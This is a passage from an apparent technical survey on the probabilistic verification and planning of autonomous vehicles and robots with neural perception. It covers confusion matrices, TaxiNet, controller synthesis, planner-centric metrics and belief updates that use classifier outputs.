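Badithela and colleagues applied the construction to a simulated car on a road of 65 cells. The sidewalk beside cell 57 holds a pedestrian, some other object or nothing throughout the run. The car must stop at cell 56 if there is a pedestrian, must not stop there otherwise, and must not stop earlier in any case. Its speed, measured in cells per step, can change by at most 1 at each step.

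The car uses top-label planning, with a new label for the sidewalk at every step. On "empty" the car speeds up to its limit, and on "object" it slows to a speed of 1. On "pedestrian" it follows a plan that is certain to stop at the right cell if the labels stay correct. One of the confusion matrices was:

| True state | Label "pedestrian" | Label "object" | Label "empty" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 10/15 | 2/15 | 3/15 |
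| Object | 2/15 | 11/15 | 2/15 |
| Empty | 3/15 | 2/15 | 10/15 |

A car that starts in cell 1 at speed 10 covers 10 + 9 + … + 1 = 55 cells while stopping, so it must slow down at every step to stop in cell 56. In the first nine steps, the labels "pedestrian" and "object" both make it slow down, so misreading a pedestrian as an object does no harm. In the last step, the label must be "pedestrian". The car stops correctly with probability (12/15)⁹ × 10/15, or about 0.09. With the same classifier, a car that never exceeds a speed of 1 needs only the last label to be right, which has probability 0.67.

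Badithela and colleagues also varied the classifier's recall, the share of pedestrians it labels as pedestrians, and its precision, the share of its "pedestrian" labels that are correct. Designers of safety-critical systems usually favour recall. In the simulations, higher recall with lower precision made the car more likely to stop for a pedestrian, but also more likely to stop for an object or an empty sidewalk, which breaks a different rule. Maximizing either measure did not satisfy all the rules. The example is very simplified. It uses the same confusion matrix whether the car is 50 cells away or next to the sidewalk, and the classifier draws a fresh label at each step even though the scene does not change.

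### An aircraft on a taxiway

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) studied TaxiNet, the neural network in an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft on the centreline of a taxiway, in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*. TaxiNet uses a camera image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the line and the angle of its heading. The researchers grouped the estimates into five positions and three headings and counted the errors on 11,108 real images. The aircraft breaks a rule if it strays more than 8 metres from the line or turns more than 35 degrees away from it.

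The confusion matrix for the heading is lopsided:

| True heading | Estimate "straight" | Estimate "left" | Estimate "right" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

If the aircraft starts on the line with a straight heading, the matrices for position and heading, combined with the controller's rules, give a probability of 0.61 that it continues straight, 0.27 that it turns right and 0.12 that it turns left. After an unnecessary right turn, it is to the right of the line and pointing right, and a second right turn would break the 35-degree rule. The controller makes that second turn with probability 0.037, so the chance of breaking the rule this way within two steps is 0.27 × 0.037, or about 1.0%. Starting with an unnecessary left turn adds almost nothing to the risk, because the network rarely misreads a left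 heading.

Păsăreanu and colleagues then added a run-time guard that rejects an image if the network's internal signals match a pattern associated with large errors. The system then takes another image, and it aborts after a fixed number of rejections in a row. The guard accepted 82.1% of the test images, on which accuracy was 65.8% for position and 76% for heading, compared with 62.4% and 70.0% on all images. These gains are modest, but with the confusion matrices for accepted images, the two-step calculation gives a failure probability of about 0.4% instead of 1.0%. One reason is that the share of right headings misread as left, the most harmful confusion here, falls from 10.7% to 4.8%. Model checking also gave lower failure probabilities with the guard in runs of up to 30 steps.

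The model also gives a tiny probability of aborting. With ten attempts allowed, the chance that the guard rejects all ten images is 0.179¹⁰, about 3 in 100 million. For this figure, Păsăreanu and colleagues explicitly assume that the images are independent draws from a distribution that stays the same over time. Successive images are unlikely to be independent in fog.

### One matrix for each condition

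A confusion matrix averages over every image in its test set. Suppose the crossing robot's classifier misses 2% of blockages by day and 34% at night, and a quarter of the test images were taken at night. The pooled miss rate is 10%, from which a designer would compute the familiar 64% chance of a collision over 50 crossings. But the chance is 18% for a robot that works only by day and 97% for one that works only at night. If each round takes place entirely by day or entirely at night, in the same proportions as the images, the average chance of a collision is 38%.

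Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, found such a difference in TaxiNet, which estimated the heading correctly for 91.25% of bright images but only 53.87% of dark ones. They built one Markov chain for each kind of lighting and computed the highest possible probability of breaking a rule over two stretches of 20 steps each, assuming the aircraft starts centred and straight with probability at least 0.9.

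| Lighting in the two stretches | Probability of breaking a rule |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 0.030 |
| Bright, then dark | 0.323 |
| Dark, then bright | 0.368 |
| Dark, then dark | 0.551 |
| Single matrix from all images | 0.307 |

The pooled matrix overstates the risk in good light by a factor of ten and understates it in the dark by almost half.

Their method analyses each kind of stretch only once. For each starting state, a matrix A gives the probability of ending in each state without a failure, and a vector b gives the probability of failure. For one stretch followed by another, the failure probabilities are b₁ + A₁b₂, so a designer can evaluate any sequence by repeating this calculation. In a second example, a model race car with a laser scanner had a worst-case failure probability of 0.338 over four left turns in a row and 0.069 over four right turns.

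When the sequence of bright and dark stretches is not known in advance, the method gives an upper limit on the probability of failure. If a stretch fails with probability at most ε whenever the aircraft's starting position meets some condition, and an aircraft that has not failed still meets that condition at the end, then the probability of failure over k stretches is at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. This has the same form as the calculation of the robot's 64%. For bright stretches, ε can be 0.01, which limits the risk over 50 stretches to about 40%. For any mixture of bright and dark stretches, ε is 0.306, and the limit exceeds 80% after five stretches, which is too high to be useful. Watson and colleagues advise caution about the absolute numbers because their models of the aircraft and the car are coarse.

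Separate confusion matrices help only with differences that someone has identified in advance. For example, the matrix for the "dark" group still combines wet and dry taxiways.

### Intervals instead of single numbers

Over a long run, sampling error in a confusion matrix leads to a larger error in the predicted chance of failure. Suppose the robot's classifier misses 10% of the blockages in the test images. The table gives the 95% confidence interval for the true miss rate and the resulting range for the chance of a collision over 50 crossings.

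| Test images of blocked crossings | Missed | Interval for the miss rate | Chance of a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 1.2% to 31.7% | 12% to 96% |
| 200 | 20 | 6.2% to 15.0% | 47% to 78% |
| 2,000 | 200 | 8.7% to 11.4% | 59% to 68% |

With 20 images, the figure of 64% is almost meaningless. An entry of zero is also uncertain. TaxiNet never mistook a left heading for a right one in 2,101 images, but the true rate could still be as high as about 0.14%.

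For larger models, the intervals are hard to carry through the calculation. Păsăreanu and colleagues computed confidence intervals for the taxiing aircraft, leaving out confusions that never occurred in the test images. Their software could not get beyond four steps in two hours, although it computed point estimates for 30 steps in less than a tenth of a second.

Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, avoid this problem with an interval Markov decision process, in which each transition has a range of possible probabilities. The model checker finds the lowest and highest chance of keeping the rule that the ranges allow. They build the ranges for an obstacle detector as follows:

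1. Divide the distance to the obstacle into bins.
2. Compute a confidence interval for the detection probability in each bin. To be 95% sure that all the intervals are right at once, 20 bins need intervals at the 99.75% level.
3. Widen each interval at both ends by the amount that the detection probability changes within the bin, as estimated by a smooth curve (a logistic regression) fitted to all the data.

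The third step is needed because a confidence interval covers only the average over the bin. In one of their tests, the detection probability at a distance of x metres was 1/(1 + exp(0.1(x − 35))). It falls from 0.62 at 30 metres to 0.38 at 40 metres, so a single bin for this range averages about 0.50. With plenty of data, the confidence interval would be narrow and contain neither 0.62 nor 0.38. Widening it by 0.24 on each side covers both. Narrower bins need less widening but contain fewer images, so their confidence intervals are wider.

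Cleaveland and colleagues tested the method on automatic braking in the driving simulator CARLA, using a standard object detector, YOLO11. They gathered 181,000 detection results from 500 runs at a constant 6 metres per second. They then ran 500 trials with the braking system on, in which the car approached a parked car at 20 metres per second from 50 metres away. It crashed in 330 of these trials. The interval model's predicted range contained the measured crash rate for every bin width they tried, but without the widening step it did so only for narrow bins. A model that used single estimated probabilities never predicted the right rate. The interval model's ranges become very wide, and so less precise, when the bins are large.

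Interval models therefore account for limited data. They also avoid averaging over unlike images, but only if the images differ in a measured quantity such as distance and the fitted curve captures the variation. They do not account for repeated errors, because they still assume that errors are independent from one step to the next. If the detector has missed an oddly shaped trailer ten times in a row, the chance of another miss may be far outside the interval.

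### Choosing the controller

The chain can also help to design the controller. The designer leaves some of the controller's settings open, computes the probability of failure for each possible choice, and keeps the best one that meets the requirements. For the crossing robot, suppose the rule is to detour at the first "blocked" label and go after k "clear" labels in a row. If each label is a fresh draw, the choices compare as follows:

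| "Clear" labels required | Collisions per crossing | Chance of a collision in 50 crossings | Value per crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 64% | 4.20 |
| 2 | 0.2% | 9.5% | 4.54 |
| 3 | 0.02% | 1.0% | 3.42 |

If the designer allows at most a 10% chance of a collision per round, the best choice is two labels. Lowering the limit to 5% makes three labels the best choice and reduces the value at each crossing by about 1.1.

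*Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems With Deep-Learning Perception Components* (Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues, 2024) automates this search with a method called DeepDECS. The method uses neural network verification techniques to quantify the classifier's uncertainty, builds that uncertainty into a Markov model whose controller settings are not yet fixed, and produces controllers that provably meet the requirements in that model. An earlier approach, *Counterexample-Guided Synthesis of Perception Models and Control* (2019), replaces the network with a simple approximate model. A verifier looks for simulated cases in which the resulting controller fails, and the method uses these cases to improve both the model and the controller.

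The proof holds only while the classifier's error rates match the confusion matrix. Fan and Lin (2025), in *Online Controller Synthesis for Robot Collision Avoidance*, modelled a robot that decides at each step whether to move or wait, based on a classifier that predicts collisions. They used PRISM to evaluate a grid of probabilities of moving after each label, requiring a safety probability of at least 90% and an expected time of at most 15 per step. The best controller had a predicted safety of 93.5%. When the robot's surroundings changed, the classifier's miss rate for collisions rose from 4.8% to 92.3%, and the same controller's predicted safety fell to 78.8%.

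Fan and Lin then ran simulations of about 150,000 steps with a classifier trained on a small part of the range of situations. The repaired system in the table retrained its classifier and chose new controller settings whenever accuracy or safety fell too low.

| System | Classifier accuracy | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Original classifier, no repair | 68.6% | 78.6% |
| Random guesses | 50.1% | 81.2% |
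| Repeated retraining and new settings | 85.9% | 90.5% |

The robot was safer with random guesses than with a classifier that was right more than two-thirds of the time, so comparing the two by accuracy would have ranked the less safe one higher. Random guessing was slower, however, with an average time of 14.3 compared with 11.8 for the classifier.

### Scoring errors by their effect on the plan

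A Markov chain needs a finite list of states, which is hard to write for a busy street. Developers of driverless cars usually compare object detectors on recorded scenes, using scores such as mean average precision (mAP), which combines precision and recall over all object classes. mAP penalizes a false detection of a car directly in front of the vehicle as much as one 30 metres behind it.

Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, proposed measuring how much the detector's errors change a driving plan. They trained a neural network on 1.2 million recorded vehicle trajectories to predict where a car will be over the next few seconds, given the map and the objects around it. The network runs once with the true objects and once with the detected ones. The score, planning KL-divergence or PKL, adds up the differences between the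 two predictions:

PKL = Σ KL( p(xₜ | true objects) ‖ p(xₜ | detected objects) ).

Here xₜ is the car's position at time t, and the sum runs over the future times. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero when they are identical. A perfect detector has a PKL of zero, and so does one whose only errors are in a car park and don't affect the plan.

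Philion and colleagues removed vehicles from recorded scenes and found that PKL penalised the loss of close and fast vehicles more heavily, while the standard benchmark score hardly changed. This weighting came from the driving data and was not programmed by hand. The planner is rough, as its most likely position was on average 1.27 metres from the real one.

PKL measures the change in behaviour, not the resulting loss. If a planner for the crossing robot assigns probability 0.99 to the correct action in either state, then mistaking a clear crossing for a blocked one and mistaking a blocked crossing for a clear one both give a divergence of 0.98 × ln 99, or about 4.5, even though the first mistake has a loss of 10 and the second a loss of 100.

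### Planning-critical and planning-invariant errors

Li and Yang (2023), in *Transcendental Idealism of Planner*, make the same criticism of PKL and propose a score that uses the planner's rewards directly. A planner that maximises expected reward compares two actions by multiplying each state's probability by the first action's reward minus the second's in that state, then adding up the results. This sum is the inner product p · ΔU, where p is the vector of probabilities and ΔU the vector of reward differences. Li and Yang call it the preference score, and the planner takes the first action if it is positive.

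If perception outputs q instead of p, the preference score changes by (q − p) · ΔU. The error q − p is the sum of a planning-critical part parallel to ΔU, which causes the whole change in the score, and a planning-invariant part perpendicular to ΔU. However large the planning-invariant part is, it does not affect the choice between the two actions.

In Li and Yang's example, a car 2 metres wide drives along the middle of a road 6 metres wide. A cone stands somewhere on a line across the road. Driving on has a reward of −10 if the cone is within 1 metre of the middle and 0 otherwise. Braking hard has a reward of −5 wherever the cone is. The cone is at the left edge, but the car's perception system places it just left of the middle. The table divides the road into six strips, measured in metres from the middle.

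| | −3 to −2 | −2 to −1 | −1 to 0 | 0 to 1 | 1 to 2 | 2 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True probability p | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reported probability q | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ΔU (driving on minus braking) | 5 | 5 | −5 | −5 | 5 | 5 |
| Error q − p | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Planning-critical part | −1/3 | −1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | −1/3 | −1/3 |
| Planning-invariant part | −2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | −1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

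The true preference score is 5, which favours driving on, but the reported score is −5, so the car brakes. The critical part of the error is [(q − p) · ΔU / (ΔU · ΔU)] ΔU = −(10/150) ΔU. It accounts for a third of the error's squared length, and the invariant part accounts for the other two-thirds.

The size of an error in metres is a poor predictor of its effect. If the system reported the cone at the right edge instead of the left, it would be wrong by 5 metres, but the score would still be 5. If the cone were really between −2 and −1 and the system reported it one strip closer to the middle, this 1-metre error would make the car brake.

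With more than two actions, there is one ΔU for each alternative to the best action. Li and Yang's score, TIP, is the largest fall in preference across these alternatives. It can detect an error that narrows the margin without changing the action, such as a false cone close to the car's path. But TIP does not measure the loss itself. In the example, the preference falls by 10, while braking needlessly loses only 5, which is the decision cost of the confusion.

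The scores also differ on which missed obstacle is worst. Li and Yang simulated a car travelling at 14 metres per second that brakes gently and needs about 30 metres to stop. PKL's largest penalty was for missing the closest obstacle. TIP's largest penalty was for missing an obstacle 30 metres away, because the car would have hit anything closer even with perfect perception.

### How well the scores predict driving

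Most of the evidence for planner-centric scores comes from human judgement. Philion and colleagues generated scenes on which PKL and the standard scores differed, and people agreed with PKL 79% of the time. Li and Yang asked ten drivers to pick the scene with the worse perception error in 258 pairs. When TIP and another score differed, the drivers agreed with TIP in 82% of cases if the other score was the standard benchmark, 66% if it was one that gives more weight to nearby objects, and 61% if it was PKL. These tests show that the scores match people's sense of danger better than accuracy does, but they do not measure collisions or other driving outcomes.

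The choice of score affects engineering decisions. In *The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics*, Guo, Caesar and colleagues (2020) computed PKL for every entry in a public detection contest and found it only somewhat correlated with mAP. The two scores also responded differently to dense traffic, high speed, curved roads and intersections. When Li and Yang trained a detector for 15 rounds, the standard benchmark score tended to rise until the end, while PKL and TIP hardly improved after the seventh round. A team using the standard score would have continued training, and one using the planner-centric scores might have stopped. Only driving tests of the detector after seven rounds and after 15 could show which team was right.

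Li and Yang point out that the same detector can receive different planner-centric scores with different planners, so only scores from the same planner are comparable. In their simulation of missed obstacles, a car that braked harder could stop in about 20 metres, so the distance at which a miss did the most harm depended on the driving style as well as on the detector.

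## Updating a belief with classifier outputs

An agent loses less to a classifier's errors if it remembers the classifier's earlier outputs. Top-label planning discards every earlier label, and a rule such as "go after two 'clear' labels in a row" keeps only a short count. A belief keeps everything from past outputs that matters for the decision, but updating it requires the probability of the image given each possible state, which classifiers do not output.

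### The two steps of an update

Suppose an agent with belief b takes action a and receives observation o. It finds its new belief b′ in two steps:

1. **Prediction.** The agent works out where its action may have led: b̄(s′) = Σ T(s, a, s′) b(s), where the sum runs over all previous states s.
2. **Correction.** It weights each state by how well that state explains the observation: b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) b̄(s′) / Σ O(s″, a, o) b̄(s″). The denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

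Taking an image does not change the crossing, so the robot's prediction step leaves its belief unchanged. After one "blocked" label, the correction step raises the probability of a blockage from 0.2 to 0.9 × 0.2 / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.18/0.26, or 0.692. If blockages cleared with probability 0.3 between images, the next prediction step would lower this to 0.485.

The arithmetic is easier in odds. The odds of a blockage start at 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. Each "blocked" label multiplies them by 0.9/0.1 = 9, and each "clear" label divides them by 9. A "blocked" label and a "clear" label cancel out, so the robot's belief depends only on the number of "blocked" labels minus the number of "clear" labels.

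### From probabilities of states to probabilities of images

The calculation above treats the label as the observation and takes O from the confusion matrix, so it does not need the unknown probability of each image. This method requires only labelled test images, but it discards the classifier's confidence.

The loss can be large. Suppose half of the robot's images are sharp and labeled correctly 99% of the time, and the other half are foggy and labeled correctly 81% of the time. Average accuracy is 90%, and the confusion matrix gives a 2.7% chance of a blockage after any "clear" label. The true chance after a "clear" label is 0.25% if the image is sharp and 5.5% if it is foggy. Going immediately is worth 9.7 on average in the sharp case and 3.9 in the foggy one, but a robot that receives only labels cannot tell which case it is in.

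An agent can keep this information by turning the classifier's probabilities into likelihoods. Let f(s | x) be the probability that the classifier gives to state s for image x, and let π(s) be the share of state s in its training data. If f is accurate for images drawn from that mix, Bayes' rule gives

P(x | s) = f(s | x) P(x) / π(s).

P(x), the overall probability of the image, is the same for every state, so it cancels in the correction step. That leaves

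b′(s) ∝ [f(s | x) / π(s)] × b̄(s),

where the sign ∝ means "proportional to". The agent divides each output by the class's training frequency, multiplies by its predicted belief and rescales the results to add up to 1.

### Counting the prior twice

The outputs of a classifier trained on data with 20% blocked crossings already reflect the rarity of blockages. If the robot leaves out the division and multiplies these outputs by its own prior, it counts that rarity twice. This mistake is easy to make because f(s | x) looks like the term that the update needs. For example, an accurate classifier of this kind outputs 0.692 for "blocked" after a blocked-looking image. With a prior of 0.2 for "blocked", the mistaken update then gives a belief of 0.36.

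The table shows the same image passing through three accurate classifiers that differ only in their training mix.

| Blocked crossings in the training data | Output for "blocked" | Belief without the division | Belief with the division |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.900 | 0.692 | 0.692 |
| 20% | 0.692 | 0.360 | 0.692 |
| 5% | 0.321 | 0.106 | 0.692 |

The classifier in the last row never gives "blocked" as its top label, so a planner that uses only the top label would always go. Its probabilities still contain as much information as those of the other two, and the division recovers all of it. If training resampled or reweighted the classes, π should be the class mix after those changes.

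The mistake grows with every image, even when the image gives no information about the crossing. Suppose fog hides the crossing completely. A classifier trained on images in which 20% of crossings are blocked should then output 20%, and a robot that starts with a 20% belief that the crossing is blocked should keep it. Without the division, that belief falls to 5.9% after one such image, 1.5% after two and 0.4% after three. The robot becomes almost certain that the crossing is clear without having seen it.

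### The crossing robot's best policy

Once the robot has a belief, it can plan as if the belief were the state. If V(b) is the value of the best policy from belief b, then V(b) is the largest of three numbers:

- 10 − 110b, the expected reward for going
- 0, the reward for the detour
- −1 + P("clear") V(b after "clear") + P("blocked") V(b after "blocked"), the value of another look

Solving a POMDP is hard in general because the number of beliefs an agent can reach grows exponentially with the number of steps. The robot's problem is small because only the lead matters.

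| Lead | Belief in a blockage | Go | Detour | Look again | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Clear" by 2 | 0.3% | 9.66 | 0 | 8.77 | Go |
| "Clear" by 1 | 2.7% | 7.03 | 0 | 8.12 | Look |
| None | 20% | −12 | 0 | 5.22 | Look |
| "Blocked" by 1 | 69.2% | −66.2 | 0 | 0.81 | Look |
| "Blocked" by 2 | 95.3% | −94.8 | 0 | −0.89 | Detour |

The best policy is to look until one label has appeared two more times than the other, then go or detour accordingly. Two looks give the same label with probability 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. Otherwise the robot's belief returns to its starting value, so the robot takes 2/0.82, or about 2.44, looks on average. It makes the wrong choice with probability 0.01/0.82, or 1.2%, in either state.

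| Policy | Average looks | Collisions per crossing | Chance of a collision in 50 crossings | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the first label | 1 | 2% | 64% | 4.20 |
| Detour at the first "blocked", go after two "clear" | 1.74 | 0.2% | 9.5% | 4.54 |
| Look until one label leads by two | 2.44 | 0.24% | 11% | 5.22 |
| Perfect classifier | 1 | 0% | 0% | 7.00 |

The best policy does better than the second because it passes more clear crossings, 98.8% compared with 81% for a robot that detours at the first "blocked" label. But it also collides slightly more often, and a designer who allows at most a 10% chance of a collision per round would have to reject it. A POMDP planner accounts for collisions only through their penalty, so a designer who wants to limit risk has to raise the penalty or add a separate constraint.

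Extra looks account for 1.44 of the 1.78 gap between this policy and a perfect classifier, collisions for 0.24, and needless detours for 0.10. These figures hold only if the classifier's errors are independent from one look to the next. If the same shadow causes the same error every time, each further look adds a penalty of 1 and provides no new information.

Counting the prior twice undoes most of the benefit. Going immediately is the best action only when the probability of a blockage is below about 1.4%. After one "clear" label, the correct probability is 2.7%, so the robot should look again. A robot that counts the prior twice calculates 0.7% and goes. It collides in at least 2% of crossings, about eight times the rate of a robot that updates correctly.

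### Perception-Based Beliefs

Schäfers and colleagues built a general method around the update with classifier probabilities, which they call Perception-Based Beliefs. It requires known rules for how states change, a set of images labelled with their states, and one assumption about the observations. In their example, a car approaches a junction with a camera that shows the traffic light and a microphone that may pick up an ambulance's siren. They assume that the image depends only on the visual part of the state, here the colour of the light, and that the other readings are independent of the image once the state is known. The observation function then splits into two factors:

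O(z | s) = O(image | visual part of s) × O(other readings | s).

If the assumption is wrong, for example because the pictures also reveal the car's position, the method ignores the extra information. The agent can still follow the resulting policy, but a better one may exist.

The classifier stands in for the first factor, and the belief update becomes

b′(s) ∝ f(visual part of s | image) × O(other readings | s) × b̄(s).

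Schäfers and colleagues assume that all visual states are equally likely beforehand, so their update omits the division by training frequencies, which would have no effect. They prove that this update matches the exact one if the classifier is perfect, meaning that f(s | x) equals the true probability of s given x.

The crossing example shows the limits of this theorem. The proof cancels the states' prior probabilities by assuming they are equal, so the classifier has to be perfect for an even mix of states. The prior in Bayes' rule has to match the mix for which the classifier's probabilities are accurate, so a designer cannot choose it independently. The method gives the correct 0.692 with a classifier trained on crossings of which half were blocked, but it gives 0.36 with one that is perfect for the real mix, in which 20% are blocked.

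Schäfers and colleagues also defend the uniform prior by treating the predicted belief and the classifier's output as two opinions and multiplying them, a standard rule for pooling opinions from separate sources. But a classifier that has learned the base rate is not a separate source, because its output already includes some of the information in the predicted belief. Their ice task probably avoids the problem, since they generated images for every combination of state and action, giving each state a similar number. For the traffic lights and flowers, they kept the original splits of public datasets. Dividing the classifier's output by the class frequencies would correct for uneven data and leave the method unchanged for even data.

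#### Rules for uncertain images

Two optional rules reduce the influence of doubtful outputs. Both use an uncertainty score u between 0 and 1 for each image.

- The threshold rule uses the classifier's output if u is at most a chosen limit, 0.1 by default, and otherwise replaces it with equal probabilities for all visual states.
- The weighting rule mixes the two, using u × (equal probabilities) + (1 − u) × (the output). If u is 0.5 or more, it uses equal probabilities alone.

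Under the uniform prior, equal probabilities leave the predicted belief unchanged, so the agent acts as if it had received no image. With u = 0.2, the weighting rule changes an output of 0.9 for "blocked" to 0.82, which multiplies the odds by 4.6 instead of 9.

Neither rule can help unless some of the classifier's outputs are inaccurate as probabilities and u indicates which ones. If the outputs were accurate, Bayes' rule would already give little weight to one close to even, and discarding it would lose the little information it carries. For u, Schäfers and colleagues tried one minus the confidence, the entropy of the output (a measure of how evenly the probability is spread), and Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the network several times with randomly chosen units switched off and measures how much the answers vary.

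#### Planners and tasks

A planner has to simulate future observations as well as process real ones. Schäfers and colleagues let it draw images from a part of the labelled dataset that they kept out of the classifier's training, and run each one through the classifier, so that its plans account for the classifier sometimes misreading an image. They tested the agent on a separate, third part of the dataset so that it saw only new images.

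They combined the update with two existing planners. HSVI (heuristic search value iteration) keeps upper and lower bounds on the value of each belief and narrows the gap between them at beliefs the agent is likely to reach. POMCP (partially observable Monte Carlo planning) represents a belief as a set of sampled states and simulates possible futures from them.

In FlowerGrid, the agent moves through a 5 × 5 grid in which each cell has its own kind of flower. It must pick one target flower, for a reward of 10, and then reach the far corner, for 100. Picking a poisonous flower ends the run with −10, and a move goes as intended only 60% of the time. In Intersection, crossing at a red light gives −100, crossing in front of an ambulance gives a further −200, and each step spent waiting gives −1. The microphone always detects a real siren but gives a false alarm half the time when there is no siren.

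The table gives average discounted rewards over 1,000 runs, or ten runs for POMCP. "No history" is a planner that uses the classifier's output for the current image as its whole belief.

| Method | Intersection | FlowerGrid | FrozenLake, 8 × 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect perception | −3.32 | 57.8 | 0.31 |
| Belief update, HSVI | −3.57 | 56.6 | 0.31 |
| With the weighting rule | −4.11 | 56.5 | 0.31 |
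| With the threshold rule | −4.47 | 52.3 | 0.31 |
| No history, HSVI | −3.41 | 45.1 | 0.31 |
| Threshold rule, POMCP | −15.7 | 30.8 | 0.26 |

Memory helped most on FlowerGrid, where the classifier was least accurate. An agent that was in one corner a moment ago cannot be in the opposite corner now, so the predicted belief rules out most of the classifier's mistakes. On the other two tasks the current image was nearly enough, and the planner without history did slightly better on Intersection. Schäfers and colleagues attribute POMCP's poor scores to a slow implementation, because its sampled beliefs stayed close to the correct ones in separate tests.

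#### Corrupted images

They then replaced a growing share of the images with noisy ones. Some had enough black and white specks to cut the classifier's accuracy to about 40%, and others consisted entirely of specks. On FlowerGrid and FrozenLake, the belief-based methods got worse more slowly than the other methods, and they beat a planner that ignores images except when almost all images were noisy.

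With many noisy images, a stricter uncertainty threshold improved results on Intersection but worsened them on FlowerGrid, where using every output unchanged worked best. Schäfers and colleagues suggest that a FlowerGrid classifier given a noisy image still narrows 25 flowers down to a few, and that replacing its output with equal probabilities discards that information. The weighting rule did well on both tasks and needed no tuning.

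All the belief-based methods lost more on Intersection than elsewhere. The traffic light classifier often gave noisy images a wrong label with high confidence, so the uncertainty score did not flag these images and the belief update did not discount their labels. One minus the confidence was a particularly poor uncertainty score there. Schäfers and colleagues had adjusted the confidence of all their classifiers to match their accuracy, but that adjustment does not carry over to images unlike those used to make it.

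### Modelling the classifier's whole output

An agent can treat the classifier's list of probabilities as a measurement and learn from data how it is distributed in each state, instead of assuming the probabilities are correct. Omidshafiei, Liu and colleagues applied this method to small flying robots that identify objects from a moving camera in *Semantic-level Decentralized Multi-Robot Decision-Making using Probabilistic Macro-Observations* (2017). They compared it with a filter that divides each output by the class prior and multiplies the results together, which is the update derived above for a state that does not change.

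In their model, if the true class is c, the output o has probability density proportional to o(c)^θ(c). A high θ(c) means the classifier usually puts nearly all its probability on the true class, and a θ(c) near zero means its outputs are scattered. With three classes, the density is (θ(c) + 1)(θ(c) + 2) o(c)^θ(c).

In one of their simulated settings, θ is 1, 6 and 20 for classes 1, 2 and 3. If the classifier outputs 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 for an image, the ordinary filter multiplies the odds of class 2 against each other class by 4/3. Starting from equal priors, it gives class 2 a probability of 99.4% after 20 such images. Under the noise model, the density of this output is 1.8 for class 1, 0.23 for class 2 and almost zero for class 3. An undecided output is evidence for class 1, because this classifier tends to be undecided on that class.

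Omidshafiei and colleagues estimated the θ values reasonably well from as few as five outputs per class, partly because the model pools information about the overall noise level across classes. In simulation, their filter needed five to ten images to identify the right class in every trial, and the alternatives needed four to five times as many.

The ordinary filter also failed on a real robot. The researchers trained a classifier on pictures of three vehicles in a well-lit room and tested it in dim light against textured backgrounds. The classifier's outputs for a quadrotor were nearly equal across the three classes. As more images arrived, the ordinary filter assigned a high probability to the quadrotor being a wheeled robot, and the probability of the correct class fell towards zero. The noise model identified the quadrotor after seven frames. When the light improved around frame 70 and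 the outputs began to favour the right class, the ordinary filter's belief hardly changed, because it had built up too much evidence for the wrong one.

The noise model can also generate artificial classifier outputs, which a planner needs to simulate the future. Omidshafiei and colleagues used it to plan a simulated relief mission for a team of quadrotors, where one available action was to look at an object until 95% confident of its class. The team did as well as it had in earlier tests with simulated observations.

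Visual Tree Search (Deglurkar, Lim and colleagues, 2023) goes further and models the images. According to Schäfers and colleagues, it learns generative models before deployment and uses them as parts of a particle filter. The filter represents the belief as a set of sampled states, moves each state according to the transition rules and weights it by how well it explains the new image. A tree search over these sampled beliefs then picks the action. The method does not need a list of labels, but it cannot simply reuse an existing image classifier.

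### Classifiers with exactly known regions

A trained network always gives the same label for the same input, although confusion matrices and noise models treat its mistakes as random. Yan, Santos and colleagues (2023), in *Point-Based Value Iteration for POMDPs with Neural Perception Mechanisms*, build this determinism into the planner. For small networks with piecewise linear units, they compute exactly which inputs receive each label, which divides the state space into polygons.

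With such a map, the agent updates its belief after each label by ruling out the positions where the classifier would not give that label. Suppose a robot is somewhere on a line from 0 to 4, and its classifier reports "cell 2" whenever the robot is between 0.9 and 2.1, although cell 2 runs from 1 to 2. After the label "cell 2", the robot must be between 0.9 and 2.1. If it moves one unit to the right, it is between 1.9 and 3.1. The label "cell 3", which the classifier gives between 2.1 and 3.0, then narrows this range to 2.1 to 3.0. The wrong labels near the edges do no harm because the planner accounts for where they occur.

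Yan and colleagues tested the idea on a car looking for a parking space in a 4 × 4 area. The network had 14 hidden units and divided the area into 62 polygons with 16 labels. The car started from one of three points but did not know which. When the penalty for hitting an obstacle was 1,000, equal to the reward for parking, the planner drove the car straight up despite the risk. When the penalty was 5,000, the planner first moved the car left, which was safe from all three points. The reward for parking depended on the label and not on the car's true position, so the car would also receive it in a region that the network mislabels as the parking space.

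They also planned for an aircraft whose networks advise the pilot to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft, and found strategies that kept it out of the collision zone. Their planner solved all the problems they report in less than an hour. These networks took only two or three numbers as input, such as a position or a relative altitude. The method does not extend to a network whose input is a photograph, because the planner would need to know both which photograph each state produces and the regions of a much larger network.

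### The loss from a wrong observation model

Most agents plan with an observation model that is only approximately right. Lev-Yehudi, Barenboim and Indelman (2023), in *Simplifying Complex Observation Models in Continuous POMDP Planning with Probabilistic Guarantees*, limit the resulting error in value. Let p be the true observation model and q the planner's. Their distance in state s is

Δ(s) = Σ | p(o | s) − q(o | s) |,

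where the sum runs over all observations. It ranges from 0 for identical models to 2 for models that never produce the same observation, which is twice the usual total variation distance. For any fixed policy over L steps, the values under the two models differ by at most

M = Σ Vmax(i) × E[Δ(sᵢ)],

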